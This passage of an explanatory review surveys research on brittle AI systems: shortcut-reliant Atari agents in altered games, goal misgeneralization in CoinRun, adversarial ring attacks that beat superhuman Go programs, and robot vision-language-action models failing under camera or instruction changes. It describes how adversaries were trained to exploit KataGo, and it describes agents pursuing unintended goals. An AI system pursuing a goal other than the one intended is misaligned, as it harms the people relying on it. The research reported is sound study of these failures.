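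The games' source code isn't public, so the researchers alter a game by editing the console's memory while it runs. An Atari 2600 has only 128 bytes of working memory, and a game keeps values such as an object's position, speed or colour in particular cells. Once they find the right cell, their software can overwrite its value at every step.

The main example is Pong. The computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so the paddle's height predicts the ball's height well. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had found that agents rely on the height of this paddle. Maps of the most influential pixels hid this because they highlighted the ball as well as both paddles, which made the agent seem to be tracking the ball.

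The LazyEnemy variation breaks the link between the opponent's paddle and the ball by keeping the paddle still until the agent has returned the ball. The software reads the memory cell that holds the ball's horizontal speed. While the value is positive, meaning that the ball is heading towards the agent, the software keeps writing the opponent's previous height back into memory.

When the opponent is motionless, the screen still shows everything the agent needs to return the ball, yet PPO's average score fell from 18 to −15 and DQN's from 19 to −15. Because the experimenters changed only the suspected feature, these drops are good evidence of a shortcut, although a motionless opponent is also unfamiliar and may disturb the learned representation in other ways. The shortcut isn't inevitable, since IMPALA, an agent trained on many copies of the game at once, fell only from 9 to 6.

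### People and agents on the same fifteen changes

Blüml and colleagues tested most agents on 17 games after 200 million frames of training each, or about 926 hours of play at 60 frames a second. The agents then played the altered games without any training on them.

For the human baseline, volunteers recruited online each played one of 15 games. They practised for 10 to 15 minutes, played the original game for 15 minutes while the researchers recorded their scores, and then played one altered version for 15 minutes. They earned a bonus for high scores. Most of the paper says the analysis kept 128 of the 160 people who finished, but one passage gives 134. At least eight people played each game.

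The table gives average scores on nine of the 15 games, before and after the change.

| Game and change | People | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo, monkeys and coconuts removed | 460 → 2,431 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Frostbite, ice floes lined up and still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| River Raid, firing restricted | 2,407 → 13,223 | 16,186 → 933 | 17,421 → 1,656 |
| Boxing, player coloured red | −3 → −1 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
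| Breakout, paddle and ball coloured red | 8 → 10 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Pong, opponent still as the ball approaches the player | −15 → −12 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved three pixels | 238 → 287 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Bank Heist, two banks replaced by police cars | 269 → 242 | 1,062 → 0 | 388 → 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

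People improved on 13 of the 15 games. The agents usually got worse, sometimes after changes that people may not notice. DQN's score in Space Invaders, for example, fell from 4,173 to 475 when the shields moved three pixels to the right.

To compare such different scores, the study subtracts the score of random play before and after the change:

change = ((M′ − R′) − (M − R)) / |M − R|

M is the player's score on the original game and R is the score from random play. M′ and R′ are the same scores on the altered game. In Pong, random play scores −20.6 on both versions. PPO went from 38.6 points above random to 5.6, a change of −85%. People went from 5.4 points above random to 8.4, a change of about +55%.

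By this measure IMPALA, one of the more robust agents, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games. Nine of these losses are clear, but the tenth, in Bowling, counts as a loss only because the score from random play rose by more than IMPALA's raw score, which went from 45 to 62.

The human gains also need careful interpretation. In Asterix, swapping the main character for Obelix raised people's average score fifteenfold, but random play also scored over nine times as high with the change, so most of the gain probably came from more generous scoring. In seven of the 13 games on which people improved, including Pong and Breakout, the 95% confidence intervals for the two human averages overlap. The same people played both versions, so the overlap doesn't rule out a real improvement, but the smaller gains are uncertain. Even so, people's scores in these games show no sign of the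 collapse that many agents suffered.

People also had some advantages. They could keep learning during their 15 minutes on the altered game, while the agents' weights stayed fixed. The paper's example instruction page, for the road-crossing game Freeway, also told players that all the cars had stopped, and the agents had no comparable message. This matters most for altered rules, such as the restriction on firing in River Raid, and very little for visual changes such as a red paddle.

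An agent sometimes still outscores people after a large drop in its score. IMPALA outscored the volunteers on 12 of the 15 original games and on five of the altered ones. PPO outscored them on 12 originals and two altered games. Most of the advantage these agents gained from hundreds of hours of play was therefore specific to the version they trained on.

Ms. Pac-Man is the least favourable case for people, whose average score fell by about a third in a new maze. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the players may have been tired, since most players' scores had already fallen slightly between practice and the first recorded session. People may also have learned a safe route that didn't exist in the new maze, which would be the same kind of overfitting. PPO lost about 95% of its raw score on this change, but the new maze isn't clearly easier than the original, so part of that loss may reflect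 difficulty.

It is unclear why IMPALA held up better than most agents. Blüml and colleagues write in the main text that it used a more complex network than the others, but in an appendix they also describe PPO's network as "IMPALA-style". They suggest that IMPALA's way of collecting data and updating the policy may have helped too, but they did not test these explanations separately.

### Agents that receive objects instead of pixels

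If an agent's encoding mixes up the ball, the paddle and the colours around them, supplying the objects separately might help. Blüml and colleagues tested several PPO agents that received objects this way. Some received simplified pictures that showed only where the objects were, while others received a list of each object's type and position. One design, SCoBots, used decision trees, which choose a move through a series of simple questions about the objects.

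Simplifying the pictures that agents received largely solved the colour problem. When the boxer turned red, the ordinary PPO agent's score fell from 99 to −1, while two agents given simplified pictures scored 80 and 96. These two agents also scored 12 on the altered Pong, compared with −15 for ordinary PPO, so they depended less on the opponent's paddle.

Object-based agents still had trouble when the way a game worked changed. They all scored zero in Kangaroo once the monkeys and coconuts were removed, and none came near its usual score in Frostbite when the ice floes stayed still. The decision-tree version of SCoBots had the best result of this group, with performance falling by less than 30% on nine of the 15 games.

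The comparison isn't quite even, because some of these agents had trained on 40 million frames instead of 200 million. Some were also weak players from the start, so their scores had less room to fall. One averaged 21 points on the original Breakout, compared with 391 for ordinary PPO. Even with a correct list of the objects on the screen, an agent must still learn from the score which objects matter and why.

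Editing memory can only change what the game stores there, which excludes the ladders in Kangaroo, for example. In the newer *JAXtari* project, an overlapping team (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) therefore rewrote more than 45 Atari games from scratch, so that researchers can change almost anything. The team trained PPO on 15 of these games and found that altered versions usually lowered its scores and rarely raised them. Some of the available changes turn bonuses into penalties, which is a fair test only if the player can tell that the bonuses are now harmful.

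Delfosse and colleagues also note that policies don't transfer directly between the original games and independently written copies, because minor programming differences disrupt the policies. Their copies do reproduce some of the failures, since agents trained on them found the same shortcuts in Kangaroo and Bank Heist. No independent group has yet confirmed the human results.

General models are not an obvious replacement for these specialised agents. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that PPO agents rank first on 14 of the 16 games compared on AtariBench, even though the benchmark pauses the game while a vision-language model computes its move.

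### Running past the coin

An agent with a low score may have lost the ability to play, or it may be playing well but pursuing the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) separated these possibilities in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* using CoinRun, a platform game from the Procgen collection. Software generates a new layout for every level, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. The player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for touching a coin, which is the only way to score.

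In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, beside a wall. The researchers then put it in random places the PPO agent could reach. The agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but it generally went past the coin to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues use the term "goal misgeneralization" for cases where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but acts as if it were pursuing a different goal from the one its reward specified. They contrast it with capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck, dies or does nothing useful. "Goal" here describes a pattern of behaviour and doesn't require the network to contain a plan or a wish.

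Their formal definition compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of situations and moves that a policy produces. The probability p_agt(τ) is the chance of that sequence if the player is pursuing some goal, averaged over many possible goals. The probability p_dev(τ) is its chance if the player is following some fixed rule with no goal assumed, averaged over many possible rules. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new setting is low and, on average,

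p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

They checked the definition on a small grid with known goals. A path that led straight to the goal's old location was over 99.9% likely to be goal-directed, while one that got stuck was about 7% likely. The calculation is impractical for anything much larger, so in CoinRun they judged the agent's goal from its behaviour.

That behaviour fits several goals, such as "move right" and "reach the wall". To distinguish them, the researchers made the end wall passable. The agent went through it all 114 times it got there, which supports "move right". The critic's predictions fitted a different goal, because they were highest just before the wall and a coin's presence made no discernible difference to them. The agent had therefore learned one substitute for the coin in its policy and another in its critic.

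The coin had some effect on the agent's behavior. The researchers calculated how often an agent that ran to the end of the level would miss an invisible coin, and the real agent missed the visible coin somewhat less often.

This is less clearly a case of brittleness than the Pong result. During training, "touch the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same reward, and the agent had no instructions about which was intended. People would probably guess the coin, since coins are prizes in many games, but the study had no human participants. In another of its experiments, which had no correct answer, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. A person given only the same experience might also choose the gem.

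The clearest mistake came in a maze with keys and chests. The agent earned points only by opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of collected keys in the corner of the screen. The reward had not become ambiguous, because spare keys earned nothing in either setting.

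The same distinction helps interpret the Atari results. In Boxing, PPO with a red player scored about the same as random play, which looks like lost competence. Kangaroo may be different, since Blüml and colleagues note that agents there concentrate on fighting enemies instead of reaching the baby kangaroo. The original game awards points for punching monkeys, so this was a sensible way to score until the altered version removed them. Confirming this explanation would require examining how the agents moved, not just their scores.

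Langosco and colleagues consider misdirected skill more dangerous than the accidents an incompetent system causes, because a competent system can use its abilities to reach states that nobody wanted.

### What varied training levels repair

CoinRun's training levels already varied in other ways, but the coin was always in the same position. Placing it at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent go past it far less often in the test, and higher percentages reduced this further. A few exceptions were enough because an agent that always ran to the right would miss some coins during training, and so earn less reward than one that went for the coin.

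A related experiment shows that the kind of variation matters. Researchers trained agents to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, then moved the cheese, but the agents still went to the corner. Placing the cheese randomly within a small region around the corner during training helped only a little. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large, presumably because heading for the corner still brought them close to the cheese most of the time.

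Training on varied levels therefore removes a shortcut when the variation breaks the link the shortcut depends on. As with any retraining, other changes remain untested, so the remedy depends on designers anticipating which changes matter. Procgen's designers generated endless new levels to encourage generalization, but a different group tested what happens when the coin is moved.

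## Superhuman Go programs that lose to a simple plan

The altered Atari games changed the picture or the way the game worked. In Go, researchers have caused a similar collapse by changing only how the opponent plays. This is still a distribution shift, because the opponent's moves help determine which positions come up.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 × 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty intersections next to a group are its liberties. A player captures an opponent's group by filling its last liberty. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

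Go programs overtook the best human players in the years after 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. KataGo, which the programmer David Wu published in 2019, was the strongest program with public code when researchers carried out the attacks described in this section.

### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo combines a neural network with search. For any position, the network assigns a probability to each possible next move and estimates each player's chance of winning. David Wu explains in an undated Go Magic interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, that search improves on these initial estimates. The program tries out promising moves and uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions.

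The search builds a tree of possible continuations. It starts from the current position and steps down the tree, one move at a time, until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the program updates its estimates for the moves that led there. Each such trip is a visit. In the basic form of the method, every step takes the move with the highest value of

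Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average chance of winning after that move, based on the search so far, and P is the probability the network gave the move. N is the number of visits to the current position, n is the number of visits to the move, and c is a constant. The second term steers the search towards moves with a high P and few visits.

Suppose c is 1 and N is 100. Move A has P = 0.5, 80 visits and Q = 0.60, so its total is 0.60 + 0.5 × 10/81, or about 0.66. Move B has P = 0.2, 4 visits and Q = 0.50, so its total is 0.50 + 0.2 × 10/5 = 0.90, and the next visit goes to B. A move with P = 0.001 and no visits gets a bonus of only 0.01, so the search may not try it for a long time. Search corrects many of the network's mistakes, but it relies on the same network both to suggest moves and to evaluate the results.

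Even without search, KataGo's 2022 network played about as well as a top-100 European player. With 64 search visits per move it was superhuman, and with 4,096 it was much stronger than any person. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

### Positions that self-play rarely produces

KataGo learns from games against itself. Both sides use search, so they play better than the network alone would. Training adjusts the network to predict the winner of each game and the moves the search preferred. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

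In self-play, if one side finds a weakness, it starts winning, and training should then repair the weakness. Some idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. But real training covers only the positions that both sides' moves lead to. If neither side steers towards a certain shape, the network gets few examples of it and doesn't learn that the shape could win games.

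Wu says that groups forming a closed ring are very rare in KataGo's training games, and that familiar rules of thumb fail on them. One such rule concerns eyes, the empty points a group encloses. A group with two real eyes is safe from capture. Players usually count an eye as false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. In a shape called the two-headed dragon, the stones form a loop that makes two false-looking eyes work as real ones, so the group survives. People also get this wrong at first but usually understand it soon after someone explains it.

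The two-headed dragon is a ring that looks dead but is safe. The attack on KataGo depends on the opposite mistake, treating a vulnerable ring as safe. The rule about eyes therefore shows why rings are unusual but does not explain the attack.

### How the ring is captured

The attacker starts with a small group that KataGo surrounds. KataGo's surrounding stones form a ring, which the attacker surrounds from outside and gradually deprives of liberties. KataGo could end the danger by capturing the small group inside, which has few liberties. Instead it plays elsewhere until the attacker captures the whole ring, which usually decides the game.

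For most of such a game, KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning stays above 99%, and it often drops sharply only one move before the capture. Search helps little before then, presumably because the network also evaluates most positions leading up to the capture as wins.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) traced the mistake to a particular part of the network. The researchers compared the network's internal encodings of two positions that differed by a single stone, so that the ring was closed in one and open in the other. The encodings were fairly similar up to the 25th layer, but a few components differed sharply in the 26th. When KataGo's developers later trained the network on ring positions, those components changed in much the same way as when the ring was broken. This suggests that the fault lies in the learned representation of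 rings, although the researchers did not confirm it by altering those components directly.

### An opponent trained to beat one program

An adversarial policy is a way of playing designed to make a particular opponent play badly. To find one, Wang and colleagues trained a network much as KataGo trains, except that it played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. During its search, it ran KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to that network's weights.

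The adversary began with random weights and would have lost every game against a strong opponent. So the researchers first trained it against an early version of KataGo, then against later versions as the adversary improved, and finally against KataGo with increasing amounts of search.

Their first adversary won on a technicality by getting KataGo to pass early, which ended the game when the scoring rules for computer Go favoured the adversary. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and its training used only 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing early and trained a second adversary, which found the ring attack. The table shows the second adversary's results against KataGo without that restriction.

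| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

The adversary used only 600 visits per move, and more visits did not help. The researchers estimated at the time that training it took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo.

These results concern KataGo's worst case, meaning its performance against the opponent that does best against it. Exploitability measures this:

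exploitability(π) = max u(π′, π) − v

Here u(π′, π) is the average result of an opponent π′ against the player π, the maximum is over all possible opponents, and v is the result of perfect play by both sides. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the players take each colour equally often, v is 0.5. The adversary's 97.3% win rate means that KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits is at least 0.473, close to the maximum of 0.5. The true value could be higher, since a better adversary may exist.

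The adversary lost to most amateurs, yet it beat KataGo, which beats amateurs. Earlier work had argued that such cycles, like the one in rock-paper-scissors, should become rarer among highly skilled players of games like Go.

Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and Go expert, studied records of the adversary's games and learned the plan well enough to use it without computer help. On a public Go server, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program run by other people. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits. Other people have since used the plan against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

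The trained adversary won far less often against programs it had not trained against, beating Leela Zero in 6.1% of games and ELF OpenGo in 3.5%. Its search still predicted KataGo's replies, but the other programs often replied differently.

### Training on ring positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from hand-made positions in which a ring attack had already begun. They later raised this share to a few tenths of a per cent. By May 2023, KataGo won all 50 test games against the original adversary with 32 visits per move. But after further training against the improved KataGo, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits per move.

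Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries against each defended program. The last column of the table compares the computing used to train each adversary with that used to train the program it attacked. The adversary's total includes the training of any earlier adversary it started from.

| Defended program | Its visits per move | New adversary's win rate | Adversary's computing as a share of the program's |
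|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

All the adversaries in the table used ring attacks. Another adversary used a different method and beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits, after training with 6% of the computing used to train that network. It got KataGo to give away two stones in a position where KataGo would then need to capture one back. Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier whole-board position, and here that rule blocked the recapture. KataGo's network had trained with this rule and received an input marking the forbidden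 moves, but it still made the mistake. The rule seldom affects which move is best, so ordinary games may have done little to teach the network when it matters.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from both kinds of attack to KataGo's training. By May, the adversary that had won 65% of its games won only 3% at the same number of visits, and the win rate of the one that exploited the gift of two stones had fallen from 91% to zero. Tseng and colleagues then trained another ring adversary, which formed a larger, oblong ring and produced the May 2024 results in the table. Because it started from an earlier adversary, the extra training took only 293 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), or 0.7% of the 41,511 GPU-days used to train the May 2024 network.

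A defender can therefore learn to stop a known attack, but an attacker can adapt cheaply.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

For the second defence, the researchers tried to anticipate new attacks. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength.

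At 256 visits, each improved KataGo soon won more than 95% of games against the adversary it had trained on. It rarely reached 100%, even though the adversary played badly by normal standards. After nine rounds, the final KataGo also beat all the earlier adversaries. But the ninth adversary, trained to beat this version, won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

The researchers also trained an adversary that had not taken part in the earlier rounds. It won 81% of games at 512 visits with only 5% of the defender's computing, again by a form of ring attack. At 4,096 visits it won just 4%. The defence therefore protected against some adversaries, provided KataGo had enough time to search.

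Hardening the network improved its worst-case play but also weakened its ordinary play. At 4,096 visits for both sides, the original 2022 network beat the hardened one in 66% of games. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the defence. More rounds might work better if researchers could find varied attacks with less computing.

*Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research, stresses that finding new attacks took more computing power than beating an undefended KataGo. That is an improvement, but the amount needed was still within reach of a research group.

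### Changing the network

Wu had suggested that the design of KataGo's network might have caused the weakness. Like the other programs that lost to the ring attack, KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer mainly combines information from neighbouring points. Such a network might learn a local method for deciding whether a group is safe, and that method might fail when a group loops around a large area. But KataGo's network also had components that combined information from the whole board.

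Tseng and colleagues tested the idea by training a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. The program learned from scratch by playing itself, with no data from KataGo. At 32,768 visits, it won two of three games against professionals. The project page, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes it as just short of superhuman.

The original adversary had never played against this program, yet it won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. An opponent that loses to amateurs would normally win none. After further training, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The transformer also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 × 11.

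The 467% in the table for this attack is high mainly because the transformer had only 563 GPU-days of training, compared with tens of thousands for KataGo. The adversary had used 2,223 GPU-days before it played the transformer. The additional training took about 409 GPU-days, or 73% of the transformer's total.

This result shows that the weakness can occur without a convolutional network, but a network's design may still affect how vulnerable it is. ResTNet, which mixes convolutional and transformer layers, played somewhat better than comparable convolutional networks. In tests on 24 games involving the ring adversary, it reduced the measured probability of a successful attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. That adversary was trained against KataGo, so the tests do not show how ResTNet would do against an adversary trained to beat ResTNet.

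KataGo has since adopted transformers. The project's training site dates the first official release with transformer support to July 2026 and the switch to transformers for self-play to late August. Its strongest reliably rated network is now a transformer. The site's updates cover gains in strength and speed but not ring attacks. The ratings don't show whether the new networks resist these attacks, because they come from games between KataGo networks, where the dangerous positions would rarely arise. An adversary trained against the new networks would be a much better test.

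### A missing concept or an ordinary worst case

There are two ways to interpret these losses. One is that the programs lack a concept people pick up easily, that a ring of stones can be captured like any other group. The other is that no program can play Go perfectly, so some strategy for beating KataGo had to exist, and the researchers simply found one.

Several facts about the tests support the second reading. The adversaries trained for hundreds or thousands of GPU-days against a fixed copy of their opponent and could check how its network would reply to any move. Nobody has trained an opponent this way against a person. A person who lost a large ring would also be more careful in the next game, whereas KataGo's weights did not change between games. Amateurs beat the adversary, but it was trained to exploit KataGo, so their wins don't show that people lack comparable weaknesses.

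Tseng and colleagues try to make the comparison fairer by examining individual decisions. They call a program human-robust if there is no point in a game at which a person of ordinary skill could take over and consistently and deliberately do substantially better. An all-knowing observer chooses the moment, but the person does not know what will happen next. None of the defended programs met this standard. The researchers judged that an amateur could find a good defence "virtually 100% of the time" in the positions that beat the programs, usually by capturing the small group inside the ring. This estimate rests on their view of how easy the moves are, and being asked to take over could alert a person to danger. But Wang and colleagues made an adversary available on a public Go server for a month, and novices beat it in normal play.

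The kind of mistake supports the first reading better than the losses alone do. Nearly all the reliable attacks used the same simple plan, rather than a deep sequence of moves that no person could follow. A person could learn this plan from game records and use it against separately trained programs. When an adversary changed the size of the ring or the stones inside it, people found the new position about as easy to defend, while a program that had learned to stop the previous version often failed again.

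Still, "missing concept" is too strong a description of recent KataGo networks. It is more accurate to say that they have learned to handle many kinds of ring without learning a rule that works for all of them. Wu says in the interview that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, because it has trained on many more examples, but he considers the underlying problem unsolved. When two groups race to capture each other, the outcome can depend on their liberties, their eyes and other groups nearby, and these factors combine in far too many ways for hand-made examples to cover.

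## Robot arms when the scene or the instruction changes

A Go program receives an exact record of the board, and its moves always have the effect the rules prescribe. A robot arm has to act on camera images and instructions in ordinary language, and small errors in its movements add up. By 2025, several systems completed more than 95% of the tasks in a popular simulated test. Some of them failed nearly every task when researchers moved the camera or asked for a different object on the same table.

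### From pictures and words to movements

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy that takes in camera pictures, a written instruction and usually the arm's current position, and outputs the arm's next movements. Most VLAs start from a vision-language model, a general model trained on pictures and text. Developers add a part that outputs actions, then train the system on demonstrations, which are recordings of a person operating a robot. They usually then fine-tune it on a smaller set of demonstrations for a particular robot and its tasks.

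This is imitation learning, which uses no reward. Training changes the weights so that, given the same pictures and instruction, the output comes closer to what the demonstrator did.

OpenVLA, a public model from 2024 with about 7 billion weights, outputs movements as a series of symbols, much as a language model outputs words. π0.5, which the company Physical Intelligence introduced in 2025, generates a short run of movements at once by a method called flow matching. Training mixes the demonstrated movement a with random noise ε:

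x = tε + (1 − t)a

The mixing share t lies between 0 and 1. The network receives x, t, the pictures and the instruction, and is trained to output the difference ε − a. Suppose the demonstrator moved the gripper 2 cm forward (a = 2), the noise ε is 6 and t is 0.5. Then x is 4 and the correct output is 6 − 2 = 4. To generate a movement, the system starts from fresh noise and subtracts the network's output in small steps. If that noise is also 6, two steps of 0.5 × 4 bring it to 4 and then to 2, the demonstrated movement.

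With either method, any feature that predicts the demonstrator's movement will serve, whether or not the demonstrator was acting on it.

### LIBERO and its familiar test tasks

LIBERO, a simulated benchmark from 2023, became the standard test for these models. It has 40 tabletop tasks for a single arm, such as putting a bowl in a drawer. The tasks are split into four suites of ten, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. Researchers usually run each task 50 times, for 2,000 attempts or "episodes". One camera views the scene from a fixed position and another sits on the robot's wrist.

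Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks. The instruction, scenery, objects and goal do not change, and only the objects' starting positions differ, by amounts too small to notice. A score of 95% is therefore an in-distribution result, which a model could achieve by repeating a recorded movement with slight corrections.

### Moving the camera, the arm and the objects

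Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed the LIBERO tasks in seven ways and tested ten models on them without retraining:

- Camera: the scene camera is up to twice as far away, views the scene from another side, or points 2° to 10° off its usual direction.
- Starting pose: the arm's joints begin at different angles.
- Layout: extra objects stand on the table, or the target is in another place.
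- Instruction: a language model rewrites the wording, for instance by adding chatter or describing an object instead of naming it.
- Lighting: the light changes in colour, direction or strength, or the shadows disappear.
- Background: the table or the room has a different surface.
- Noise: the pictures are blurred or otherwise degraded.

The table gives the percentage of successful episodes for six of the models.

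| Model | Standard | Camera | Starting pose | Layout | Instruction | Lighting | Background | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 31.6 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 77.1 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 72.3 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 58.3 | 36.7 | 76.5 | 80.1 | 87.9 | 90.4 | 73.8 |
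| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 34.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 70.4 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 |

Fei and colleagues summarise the results by saying that success rates fell from 95% to below 30% under "modest" changes of camera and starting pose. That summary fits π0, an earlier relative of π0.5, for both changes and UniVLA for the camera change, but OpenVLA-OFT kept more than half its successes when the camera moved. Some of the changes also aren't modest, since placing the camera twice as far away noticeably changes the picture.

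Some of the differences between models come from whether they have a wrist camera. OpenVLA-OFT lost 37.4 points under camera changes with a wrist camera and 78.5 points without one, because the wrist picture stays almost the same when someone moves the scene camera. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the scene camera, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43% to 67% of episodes. Low sensitivity to lighting may therefore come from having a second, more stable picture, so it is weak evidence of how the network encodes the scene camera's picture.

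Fei and colleagues tested two changes to the layout separately, adding extra objects and moving the target. For five of the models, extra objects lowered success only slightly, but moving the target lowered it a great deal. Zhou and colleagues shifted the target progressively further from its usual position. Success fell to zero beyond 0.2 of the simulator's length units for OpenVLA and π0, and beyond about 0.4 for π0.5. The gripper often went to where the object had been in the demonstrations.

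When two changes were combined, OpenVLA-OFT also consistently did worse than it would have if their effects were independent. For example, if one change leaves a robot with 60% of its successes and another leaves it with 80%, independent effects would leave it with 48% (0.6 × 0.8) under both. This matters in real use because a new kitchen changes the camera angle, lighting and layout all at once.

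None of these studies measured people on the same changes. People recorded the demonstrations, so human operators can evidently do the tasks, and a different tablecloth or a slightly raised arm would hardly trouble them. It is less clear how well they would do with only a single picture from an unfamiliar angle.

### When the instruction hardly matters

In the table, rewriting the instruction lowered success less than moving the camera did. To test whether this reflected good language understanding, Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction. Its success rate barely changed on the Object suite and dropped sharply only on the Long suite. They then kept the scene and changed the request, for example by asking for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup when both were present. Success fell almost to zero, and the arm usually went on performing the original task.

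Zhou and colleagues show several similar failures. They replaced the salad dressing with a tin of soup, then asked a model to put the dressing in the basket, and the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing, the gripper closed on empty air in the usual spot. When they gave the model a string of random letters as the instruction, the arm made nearly the same movement.

The tests with a missing object and a meaningless request are hard to interpret because they have no correct answer. A person would ask what was meant, but a VLA can only move the arm, and no demonstration taught it to keep still. The tests do show that the arm's movement depended little on the words or on whether the object was there. In another test by Zhou and colleagues, which has a clear right answer, a model could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but it consistently failed when a single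 instruction asked for both.

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, explain how imitation can produce a policy of this kind. They trained a VLA on LIBERO with all the instructions hidden and compared it with an ordinary one:

| LIBERO suite | Trained with instructions | Trained without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
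| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the first three suites, each scene has only one task, so the picture alone determines the right movement. In the Goal suite, the same scene is used for several tasks. The suite has ten tasks, and a robot that performed one of them at random would succeed about 10% of the time, close to the 9.8% in the table.

Lian and colleagues express this as a limit on how much the instruction can contribute. If v is the picture, ℓ the instruction and a the action, then

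I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

H(ℓ | v) is the uncertainty about the instruction, in bits, once the picture is known. I(ℓ; a | v) is the information that the instruction and the action share beyond what the picture gives. With ten equally common tasks in one scene, the uncertainty is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. With one task per scene, it is zero, so training cannot reward using the instruction. The scene is then a shortcut, like the opponent's paddle in Pong.

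This can also happen outside LIBERO, because people often record robot data by repeating one task many times in one place. Lian and colleagues added a training term that favours actions from which the instruction can be inferred. On four tasks in a simulator unlike the training data, this raised the average success rate from 55.2% to 66.5%.

*Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports a related failure on a real robot. The researchers recorded 16 demonstrations of each of two tasks, such as rotating a carrot and moving a banana back, and then asked the robot to rotate the banana. Over four such pairs of tasks, the π0.5 model scored 95.8% on the combinations of skill and object it had trained on and 38.2% on the swapped ones. The scoring gave one point for the right object, one for the right skill and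 one for finishing the task, so a robot that always picked the right object but repeated the old skill would score 33.3%. π0.5 behaved roughly this way. When asked to rotate the banana, it went to the banana but moved it back.

Tsagkas and colleagues built a model that encodes the object's location and the requested skill separately, and they hid the detailed picture from it in half of the training steps. It scored 91.7% on the swapped combinations. But in a LIBERO-Plus test, its success rate fell from 88.6% to 9.8% when the camera moved, even though it received the objects' outlines directly from the simulator.

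### Newer models and more varied training

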